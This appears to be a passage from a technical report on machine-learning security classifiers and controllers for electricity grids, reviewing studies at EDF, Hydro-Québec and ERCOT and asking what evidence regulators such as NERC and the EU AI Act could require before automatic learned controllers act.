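Wehenkel and Pavella (1994), in *Decision Tree Based Transient Stability Method*, tested such trees with Électricité de France (EDF), the French power company, on a 561-bus model of the French grid. Their study went through the first four of the five usual steps:

1. Generate operating states. They drew 3,000 at random around a large power plant in Normandy, varying the load, generation and voltages. Nine in ten states had one or two lines out of service.
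2. Label each state by simulation. For three severe faults, they computed the critical clearing time, which is the longest a fault can last before generators lose synchronism. Protection takes 155 milliseconds to clear the worst of these faults, so a state with a shorter critical time counts as unstable.
3. Train the model, here on 2,000 of the states.
4. Validate it on the other 1,000.
5. Update it when the grid changes.

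With the dividing line at a critical time of 155 milliseconds, the trees mislabelled 1% to 2% of the test states. When the researchers moved the line to the median critical time, about 235 milliseconds, the error rate rose to between 7% and 11% because many more states were close to the line.

Each step can introduce errors that the final test won't reveal. In a later EDF study of voltage problems in Brittany, Wehenkel reports that the researchers drew 13,513 random states and discarded 8,513 because the power flow calculation found no usable solution. The discarded states may have included highly stressed ones, the most important ones for training. Insecure states are also usually rare in the data, so some developers make extra ones by blending existing examples, without simulating the new states to check their labels.

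### When 99% accuracy is worthless

Suppose 100 of 10,000 test states are insecure. A model that labels every state secure is 99% accurate, but an operator couldn't use it because it misses every insecure state. A second model that catches 95 of the 100 and raises 200 false alarms would be usable, although its 205 mistakes lower its accuracy to 97.95%.

In the EDF test set for the worst fault, 70 of the 1,000 states were unstable, so a model that labeled every state stable would have been 93% accurate. One of the trees sorted states into four classes by critical clearing time. It put 11 of the 70 unstable states into a stable class and 16 stable states into the unstable one. It was therefore wrong about stability in 2.7% of all states but missed 16% of the unstable ones.

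All 11 missed states were in the class just above the dividing line. An operator who treated that class as a warning would have caught all of them, but would also have had 175 more false alarms.

### Learning from Hydro-Québec's own tables

The Canadian utility Hydro-Québec carries power from James Bay to Montréal over very long lines, which can carry only so much before the system becomes unstable. Its engineers had worked out the limits by hand from selected simulations and stored them in tables for the control room computer to look up. Wehenkel and colleagues generated 12,500 grid states, with up to six lines out of service, and trained a decision tree to predict whether each was stable.

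The tree misclassified 4.3% of 2,500 test states. It classified 30 of 1,622 clearly unstable states as stable, a missed alarm rate of 1.85%, and also missed 23 that were only slightly unstable. A small neural network cut the overall error to 2.4% but took 60 hours to train, compared with one hour for the tree.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The labels came from the existing tables, not from new simulations, so a perfect tree would only have reproduced the tables, including any mistakes in them. About two thirds of the states were unstable, far more than on an ordinary day. The study was meant to test whether machine learning could produce such operating limits more systematically, and it did not put the tree into service.

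Wehenkel wrote in 1997 that, despite repeated attempts, learned security models still had no large-scale industrial applications. He expected some major power companies to start using them routinely for security studies before long.

### Churchill Falls

Hydro-Québec came closest to letting a learned model decide an automatic action, at Churchill Falls, a 5,500 MW hydroelectric plant in Labrador. If a fault disconnects two of the three lines leaving the plant and also bypasses equipment that supports the third, the plant can lose synchronism with the grid. A remedial action scheme prevents this by immediately tripping some of the generators, and the engineers have to decide in advance how many to trip.

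The existing rule depended on the transfer margin, the gap between the power on the lines and the most they could safely carry. With a margin of 400 MW or less, the scheme tripped eight generators. Huang, Vanier and colleagues (2004), in *Operation Rules Determined by Risk Analysis for Special Protection Systems at Hydro-Québec*, checked this rule against real operating conditions. They took 10,000 snapshots of the grid from several years of records and kept about 4,600 in which all three lines were in service. They then ran about 13,000 simulations to find the smallest number of generators that had to be tripped to keep the grid stable in each case.

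The old rule never tripped too few generators in these cases, but it usually tripped too many. It tripped eight in 2,130 cases, but only 205 of those needed that many. On average, it tripped 2.70 more generators than necessary.

The researchers then trained a regression tree, which predicts a number instead of a label. Eight of the 236 measurements they gave it mattered. Because its predictions were as likely to be too low as too high, they added 0.45 to each one and rounded up, so a prediction of 2.3 became three generators and 2.7 became four. This cut the average excess from 2.70 to 1.08.

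Hydro-Québec's engineers still rejected the tree because it tripped too few generators too often. They used it to see which measurements mattered, then wrote a new fixed rule by hand. The rule looks up one number from the transfer margin and another from the plant's spinning reserve (unused capacity on generators already running), and trips the smaller number of generators. With a margin of 650 MW and a reserve of 1,050 MW, the old rule trips seven generators and the new one trips three. The average excess under the new rule was 1.62.

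The trees were therefore never used to control the grid directly. The engineers gave up a third of the tree's improvement for a rule they could read. The rule also tripped too few generators in fewer cases, and they expected it to hold up better when equipment was added or taken out for maintenance. Huang and colleagues wrote that the new rules would be implemented, but their results all come from simulation and don't show how the rules performed in service.

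### Trials and current use

In 2007, researchers published a similar scheme for Entergy, a utility in the southern United States. Their decision trees used phasor measurements, which record voltages and currents at distant substations at the same moment. They tested the trees on simulated cases of Entergy's grid, so this was also a study, not operational use. As part of Hydro-Québec's continuing research, Huang, Vanier and colleagues (2010) used decision trees to predict how much power the grid could carry as lines and other equipment went in and out of service (*Topology information based decision trees to predict dynamic transfer limits*).

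A few operators have tried learned models in control rooms. Cremer and Strbac (2019), in *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment*, mention tests in Canada and in iTesla, a large European research project on security tools for transmission grids. They call the results promising but say several problems remained, and they describe no routine use afterwards. According to them, most operators don't assess dynamic security in real time and instead apply stricter limits on ordinary loadings and voltages.

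The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, uses machine learning to forecast how much energy is stored in batteries and how much power large flexible customers will use, according to its review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). It is also developing a tool to find errors behind unusual market prices. Almost 30 years after Wehenkel's forecast, this major operator is keen on machine learning but still uses it mainly to predict quantities, and the review describes no security classifier among its current uses.

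### Choosing when to raise an alarm

Much of the later research is about reducing the harm from missed alarms. A classifier usually produces a score between 0 and 1, and a state is labeled secure if its score is above 0.5. This threshold treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, although a false alarm may cause some unnecessary redispatch and a missed alarm may cause a blackout.

Cremer and Strbac choose the threshold from the costs. Let q be the probability that the grid would be secure after a certain fault, and p the probability that the fault happens. A missed alarm costs M and a false alarm costs F. Calling the state secure then carries a risk of Mp(1 − q), and calling it insecure carries a risk of F(1 − p)q. The first risk is smaller only if

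> q > Mp / (Mp + F(1 − p)).

Suppose a missed alarm costs 1,000 times as much as a false one. If the fault has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the alarm should sound when the state is less than 50% likely to be secure. If a storm raises the fault's probability to 1 in 100, that threshold rises to 91%. A state that is 80% likely to be secure would therefore set off an alarm in the storm but not in calm weather, without retraining the model.

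The formula works only if q is a real probability. Of the states that the model considers 80% likely to be secure, about 80% should turn out to be secure. Raw scores often don't match observed frequencies this way. Calibration corrects them by using data kept out of training to fit a curve that converts scores into observed frequencies. On a 6-bus test grid, it reduced the typical gap between predicted and actual frequencies from about 28 percentage points to about 5. Without calibration, using the cost-based threshold could leave the risk high.

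On the same small grid, one tree's overall error of 0.9% was misleading because the tree missed 5.4% of the insecure states.

Cremer and Strbac then tried the method on data from the French transmission grid, with 11 contingencies and 1,500 test states. The labels recorded whether equipment was overloaded after the fault, averaged over the simulated period, so the test covered static rather than dynamic security. The classifiers were wrong in 1,093 of 16,500 cases, or 6.6%.

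To deal with those errors, the researchers ranked all the cases by the risk of trusting the classifier and checked the riskiest ones with the conventional method. Checking 1,167 cases, 7% of the total, halved the remaining risk, while correcting half of the wrong predictions took 2,215 checks. However, the researchers picked the costs and fault probabilities at random from short lists, so the reduction in risk depends on invented numbers. The risk rose sharply when their estimates of both were wrong by a factor of ten for every contingency, although the method still did better than an ordinary classifier.

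### Why so few operators use them

Missed alarms are the best-documented obstacle, since Hydro-Québec's engineers gave them as their reason for rejecting the tree. But they can't be the whole explanation, because developers can move the threshold to get fewer missed alarms and more false ones, and operators can check doubtful cases by simulation.

ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to models being hard to interpret. Bugaje, Cremer and colleagues (2021) agree in *Selecting decision trees for power system security assessment* that operators must be able to inspect a model. By their measure, choosing trees for simplicity and cost as well as accuracy made them 80% more interpretable with almost no loss of accuracy. But decision trees have been fairly readable since the 1980s and still aren't common in control rooms, so poor interpretability doesn't explain much of the slow adoption either.

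Keeping the models up to date is probably a bigger problem. Most developers train a separate model for each contingency, and a change in topology can make its training data out of date. At Churchill Falls, the researchers had to drop more than half of their snapshots, mostly because not all three of the plant's lines were in service, so the new rule covers only one layout and one kind of event. ERCOT warns that engineers would have to keep retuning models as the grid evolves, and says that few of its staff are trained to do it.

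The full French data set covers 1,980 contingencies, and Cremer and Strbac estimate that one simulation takes about 57 seconds. Labelling 3,500 training states for every contingency would take almost seven million simulations. If each simulation ran on a single processor, 1,000 processors would need about four and a half days, and a storm can change the grid's topology several times in that period.

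The same 1,000 processors could simulate all 1,980 contingencies for the grid's current state in about two minutes. This weakens the original case for learned DSA, which was that simulation took too long. Wehenkel noted in 1997 that the time for a typical simulation had fallen from an hour to a few minutes within three years. Classifiers therefore have much less to offer an operator who only wants to know whether the grid is secure now. They keep their advantage when operators want to examine thousands of possible states for the next day, or when a simulation has to follow slow changes over many minutes.

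Operators also prefer deterministic rules such as N-1, which they consider simpler than probabilities and good enough. Cremer and Strbac treat this as conservatism more than a technical barrier, but their formula gives operators a reason to hesitate. With the same costs as before and a fault probability of 1 in 10,000, the threshold falls to 9%. The model would then classify a state as secure even if it were 85% likely to fail after that fault. This may well minimise expected cost, but an operator bound by N-1 can't use the threshold, because the rule requires the grid to survive the fault however unlikely it is.

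### From advice to action

If a classifier misses an insecure state, the grid is unharmed unless the corresponding fault occurs, and an operator or a simulation can catch the error before then. A controller can overload a line by its own action, even without a fault. The acceptable error rate is therefore lower for a controller, and even the classifiers had trouble meeting the engineers' standard.

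Using a classifier as a safety filter for a controller creates a further problem, because the controller may favor the insecure actions that the classifier misses. Suppose a topology policy considers 200 switching actions, 20 of which would leave the grid insecure, and the classifier misses 5% of insecure states. If its mistakes are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one bad action gets through. The policy may then choose that action because it looks cheapest. Developers who measured missed alarms on random states would underestimate how often this happens, because the policy doesn't choose at random. For the same reason, a classifier that is well calibrated on random states can be poorly calibrated on the states the policy chooses.

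Developers could apply the method used at Churchill Falls directly to emergency control. They could train a load-shedding policy, find out which measurements it relies on, and write a fixed rule that uses only those. The rule would perform somewhat worse than the policy, but engineers could test it like any other remedial action scheme.

Simulation is fast enough to help check slower controllers. If a topology policy acts every five minutes, operators with enough processors have time to simulate every contingency on the French list before carrying out each proposed action. Operators with fewer processors could rank cases by risk, as Cremer and Strbac do, to decide which contingencies to simulate first.

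## What evidence could operators and regulators accept?

At Churchill Falls, Hydro-Québec's engineers had to decide for themselves how many errors to accept. An operator considering a learned controller today is in much the same position, because no grid regulator appears to have set a test that such a controller must pass.

Official guidance has mostly dealt with who makes the decision. NERC said in a November 2024 white paper that operators should have the final say on AI-generated actions. Grid operators describe their own plans in similar terms. ERCOT writes about systems that give operators recommendations at critical moments, and *AI in Power Systems* (2024), a brief from ISON, a group of system operators, treats AI as automated decision support. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025 that describes good practice but sets no technical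 test for a controller.

Operators can have the final say over a topology policy that acts every five minutes, but emergency load shedding leaves no time for that. The closest existing model for automatic action is NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* standard (PRC-012-2), which took effect in the United States in January 2021. In *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, Henneberg and Erwin, two engineers who helped write the standard, count 552 remedial action schemes in North America, more than half of them in the west.

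### How an automatic scheme gets approved

Before a new scheme goes into service, its owner has to send a file of evidence to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the grid across a wide region. The file covers the contingencies the scheme should handle, its detection logic and settings, its actions, and the studies showing that those actions work. The coordinator normally has four months to review the file. The owner must resolve every reliability problem the coordinator finds before putting the scheme into service.

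Much of the review concerns what happens when the scheme itself malfunctions. NERC gives the example of a short circuit that would make a power station unstable unless the scheme trips one of the station's generators. If a single failed relay stops the scheme from acting, the station loses stability and the grid fails a test it should pass. The owner can fix this with a duplicate relay, a backup action or a scheme that trips more than it needs to.

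The scheme may also act when it shouldn't. If any single component malfunctions and triggers it, the grid must remain stable, avoid cascading, and stay within equipment ratings and voltage limits. Some owners guard against false triggers by requiring two out of three devices to agree.

The checks continue after a scheme enters service. Planners must re-evaluate each scheme at least once every five full calendar years. Texas RE (2025), which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, gives 1 January 2026 as the date for the first evaluations. Whenever a scheme operates, or fails to operate when expected, its owner has 120 days to analyse what happened. If an evaluation, test or incident reveals a fault, the owner has six months to produce a plan for correcting it.

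The standard doesn't require a mathematical proof at any stage. The evidence consists of simulation studies, engineering review and tests of the equipment.

### Would a learned controller count?

PRC-012-2 applies only to schemes that meet the definition of a remedial action scheme, which NERC's *"Remedial Action Scheme" Definition Development* (2014) explains. The definition covers schemes "designed to detect predetermined System conditions and automatically take corrective actions", such as tripping generators, cutting off load or reconfiguring the grid, and it has fourteen exclusions. The table applies the definition to several kinds of learned controller.

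| What the controller does | Remedial action scheme? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends switching to an operator | No | It takes no automatic action |
| Carries out a fixed sequence that an operator starts | No | The operator made the decision |
| Switches lines by itself to relieve an overload after an outage | Probably | It reconfigures the grid to correct a problem |
| Sheds load from a central computer when voltage is low | Yes | NERC names this case |
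| Sheds load through separate relays that each respond to low voltage | No | Another standard covers these relays |
| Switches distant capacitors for routine voltage control | No | Operators would otherwise switch them by hand |
| Regulates a generator's voltage | No | NERC excludes generator controls |

NERC distinguishes between an operator who starts an action and one who arms a scheme that must then detect dangerous conditions itself. A load-shedding policy that an operator arms each day would therefore still need a review, because arming it doesn't count as approving what it does later.

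The word "predetermined" is harder to apply to a learned controller. A conventional scheme has a written trigger, such as the loss of two named lines, whereas a learned load-shedding policy responds to voltage patterns that nobody has listed. Henneberg and Erwin point out that a scheme must meet the whole definition to qualify, so a vendor could argue that a neural network falls outside it because nobody can say in advance what will trigger it. If that argument were accepted, the controller would escape review.

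That argument is weak because NERC applies the definition based on what a scheme does, regardless of the hardware or platform it runs on. The definition even covers individual automatic functions inside the control room's energy management system. An operator can also settle the question by listing the conditions in which the controller is supposed to act, which reviewers need anyway.

The exclusions leave a larger gap, because a learned voltage controller can affect hundreds of buses and still fall outside the standard if its function counts as routine. Planners would have to include its automatic actions in their TPL-001-5.1 studies, but nobody would have to review the controller before it went into service.

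### When every component works and the decision is wrong

NERC lists the components whose failure an owner may need to consider: relays, sensors, communications, power supplies, control circuits and the devices that process the scheme's logic. A neural network runs on one of these logic devices, so a grid that relies on the controller must still meet its performance requirements when that device fails. A second device would solve this problem, but two devices running the same neural network will make the same mistakes.

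Voting has a similar weakness. Suppose an operator trains three networks separately, and each makes a wrong decision in 1% of emergencies. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong in about 0.03% of emergencies. But if an error in the simulator they all trained on misleads all three in 0.2% of emergencies, the vote will be wrong in about 0.22%, roughly seven times as often. To estimate the benefit of voting, engineers have to measure how often the networks fail together.

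The rule on unintended operation fits neural networks badly because it covers only operations caused by a single malfunctioning component. That makes sense for fixed logic, which acts only on its trigger when all its parts work. But a neural network can cut off customers on a healthy grid even when every sensor and computer is working correctly. Reviewers will leave out this error, the most important one, if they read the rule literally.

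The coordinator could read it more broadly. Its checklist refers to the effects of incorrect operation, and it can ask for any information that bears on reliability. The coordinator could treat the neural network's entire output as one component that can fail in any way. The owner would then have to show that the grid survives the most harmful action that the filters allow.

Finding the most harmful action can take many simulations. NERC observes that a conventional scheme often does the most harm when it takes all its programmed actions at once, so if a scheme can cut off ten blocks of load, engineers might test the case in which it cuts off all ten. A learned policy might choose any of 1,023 combinations of those blocks, and a partial one could be worse. For example, cutting load only in the north might push more power onto a crowded line to the south, while cutting load in both regions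 might not. Engineers would therefore have to simulate all 1,023 combinations with each outage.

A failure to act is hard to identify because a neural network has no written rule for when to act, so someone has to define separately when it should have acted. Operators could set a simple condition, such as voltage staying below a certain level for half a second. They could also replay each disturbance in simulation afterward and check whether some available action would have helped.

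Periodic functional tests provide less information about a neural network than about a conventional scheme. If a conventional scheme acts above 500 MW, engineers can feed in 499 MW and then 501 MW and see whether its response changes. For a neural network, the same kind of test can confirm that measurements arrive, that the computer finishes in time and that commands reach the breakers, but not that the network makes good decisions on other inputs. Engineers can make the test more useful by storing a few thousand inputs with the approved version's outputs. If the installed version gives different outputs, something has changed since the review.

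### Keeping the impact limited

PRC-012-2 sets lighter requirements for "limited impact" schemes, meaning those that can't cause or contribute to cascading, instability, voltage collapse or similar problems on the main grid, whether they operate by mistake or fail to operate. The reliability coordinator decides whether a scheme qualifies. The owner of a qualifying scheme can skip the single-component tests and needs a functional test only every 12 years, instead of every six. NERC's examples include a central load-shedding scheme that protects a contained area from voltage collapse.

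The western grid already had a similar class of schemes, which NERC accepts as a starting point for existing schemes. A scheme qualified if its failure to operate would cause the loss of less than 300 MW of load and less than 1,000 MW of generation, and would not violate the regional planning criteria.

This class suits learned controllers because engineers can limit the harm from a wrong action without analysing the neural network. For instance, they can connect the controller only to breakers that supply 50 MW of customers, so that no network output can disconnect anyone else. They can then simulate the loss of any part of that load.

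However, such a limit doesn't protect against a failure to act. Suppose operators allow more power through a corridor because they expect the controller to shed those 50 MW in time. If it doesn't, the corridor's lines may trip and start a cascade. A controller therefore has limited impact only if the main grid can do without it, and that can change as operators come to rely on it. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that an audit of AI use at New York's utilities cited a risk in "growing dependency".

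A learned controller in this class would also need more frequent tests than the standard requires. A developer who retrains a policy every year would produce a dozen versions in the 12 years between functional tests.

### Does retraining need a new review?

Under PRC-012-2, the owner of a scheme must obtain a new review before making a "functional modification", which includes changing the conditions the scheme monitors, the actions it takes, or its logic, except to correct existing errors. Adjusting a trigger doesn't count. In NERC's example, a scheme arms when the flow on two lines exceeds 500 MW, and the owner can lower that threshold to 450 MW without a review.

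Coordinators should treat every retraining as a change in logic, even if a vendor calls it a change in settings because only the network's weights change and its structure stays the same. Engineers can't predict the effect of changing thousands of weights the way they can predict the effect of moving a threshold by 50 MW. Retraining can also damage abilities that the old policy had, as it did with the wind farm controller.

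A second safeguard is CIP-010, a NERC cybersecurity standard under which utilities record the approved configuration of important computer systems and control changes to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a vendor can change how a tool behaves by updating its model without altering anything in this record, so the utility's process for approving changes may miss the update.

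FERC (2026) approved CIP-010-5, a new version of CIP-010, in March 2026. It allows utilities to manage changes in ways beyond comparing a system with a fixed record. NERC wrote it mainly for virtual machines, which can move between physical computers, and not for learned models. Under NERC's timetable, it becomes mandatory on 1 July 2028, but utilities can adopt it earlier if they notify their regional enforcement body.

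Even the new version is a security rule, so it can help show that someone authorised an update but doesn't test whether the updated policy sheds the right load. Operators need both checks and can link them. When a policy passes its grid tests, engineers can compute a cryptographic hash of its weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if even one weight did. The control system can then block any version whose hash isn't on the approved list. This also rules out a policy that keeps learning in service, because its weights would no longer match the tested version.

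### What Europe will require

The European Union's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. The Act's preamble describes such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function.

A learned scheme that sheds load to prevent a voltage collapse would probably qualify, but a policy that adjusts voltages to reduce power losses probably wouldn't. Topology control is harder to classify because it can protect lines from overheating but is also part of everyday grid operation.

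Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, check that their data are suitable, document the design and keep automatic logs. People must be able to oversee the system and stop it. For load shedding, people can only supervise the controller as a whole, because nobody could approve each action in time.

The provider must also test the system against measures and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. These must suit the system's intended purpose, but the Act gives no numbers, so it doesn't specify whether a grid controller may fail once in 1,000 emergencies or once in 10 million. For electricity supply, the provider can assess its own compliance without an outside body. NERC's process is stricter here, because the reliability coordinator must approve a scheme before its owner can use it.

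The two sets of rules may also treat retraining differently. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and assessed at the outset don't count as substantial. A provider could therefore describe its retraining procedure in the first assessment and argue that each new version is already covered.

These duties will apply to uses such as electricity supply from 2 December 2027. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had entered into force.

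### A graded scheme (author's synthesis)

The four levels below combine these rules with the test methods described earlier. They are the author's synthesis, and no regulator has adopted them. Each level also requires the evidence listed in the rows above it in the table.

| Role of the controller | Main danger | Evidence to add |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Operators come to trust bad advice | Shadow mode on live data; separate rates of missed and false alarms; tests on layouts and storms kept out of training |
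| Operator-approved action | Operators approve a harmful action out of habit | A contingency check of every proposed action; closed-loop tests on the planning contingencies; an adversarial search; a comparison of predicted and measured effects |
| Automatic action, limited impact | The controller acts wrongly or not at all, with nobody there to step in | Simulations showing that the grid survives both the worst permitted action and no action; limits enforced outside the neural network; a review before service and after each retraining |
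| Automatic action, wide impact | One wrong decision starts a cascade | A proven fallback that takes over in time; detailed dynamic simulation with real controllers and relays; separate limits on the rates of minor and severe failures; independent review; a record of limited automatic operation |

When a controller only gives advice, operators can reject bad recommendations, so a moderate error rate is tolerable. The evidence should show that operators make better decisions with the advice than without it. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a large grid operator in the eastern United States, describes five core needs for deploying AI and sustaining it over the long term. A controller will still need people to maintain it after it passes its first tests.

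Operator approval adds less protection than it may seem to. If a policy proposes 20 actions a day, 1% of them are harmful, and operators catch nine in ten of the harmful ones, about seven harmful actions a year would still reach the grid. An automatic contingency check before each action should catch many of these. Engineers can measure how often operators catch harmful recommendations by planting some in a training simulator and counting how many the operators approve.

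For automatic action with limited impact, most of the safety evidence comes from outside the neural network. The policy can still disconnect customers unnecessarily, so the operator should also limit how often that may happen and use the rule of three to calculate how many test runs without an unnecessary disconnection would support that limit.

At the highest level, an emergency controller may have to cut off thousands of megawatts to save the grid, so the safety case can't rest on limiting the controller to harmless actions or on the grid surviving without it. The published evidence for every learned controller discussed so far falls short of what this level requires. Until that changes, operators can use a fixed rule based on a trained model, as at Churchill Falls.

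A controller can move between levels of autonomy. If the grid enters an untested layout, the control system can automatically switch a topology policy from acting on its own to advising operators. An emergency load-shedding policy would need a conventional scheme to take over, because advice would arrive too late. After retraining, a policy should return to shadow mode and move up again as it passes its tests, though engineers can reuse any result that doesn't depend on the neural network's weights.

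### Should regulators demand proof?

Venzke and colleagues found that tests can miss very large errors in their neural networks for optimal power flow. Those networks didn't control a grid, but a neural controller could have similar hidden errors. One wrong decision can also affect millions of people who never agreed to the risk, so operators and regulators have good reason to demand more than a low average failure rate.

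But existing schemes have never had to meet such a standard. PRC-012-2 accepts simulation studies, and aviation regulators didn't wait for a complete proof of ACAS X. A proof would also hold only for a model of the grid, and the 1996 outage showed how wrong a respected model can be. Demanding proof for every learned controller could keep a worse conventional scheme in service, like the old rule at Churchill Falls, which usually tripped too many generators.

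A learned controller needs many more tests than a conventional one to convince reviewers that it meets the same safety standard. Engineers can predict what a fixed rule will do between two tested states, but they can't do this for a neural network without a proof that covers the range in between.

Operators and regulators could most reasonably demand proof where a mistake could cause a cascade and, elsewhere, a comparison with the existing scheme. Engineers can often prove that a filter blocks a forbidden action, or check every permitted action under each single outage on the planning list, without proving anything about the neural network. They can compare ordinary performance by running the old and new controllers on the same events, as aviation testers did with ACAS X and its predecessor.

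Reviewers should look closely at the events in which the learned controller does worse than the rule-based one. On the synthetic Texas grid, the learned controller cut off less load on average but did worse in about 170 scenarios. An operator could reasonably accept it if it cut off slightly more load in each of those. If it caused a blackout in even one of them that the rule-based controller would have avoided, the lower average would not justify using it.
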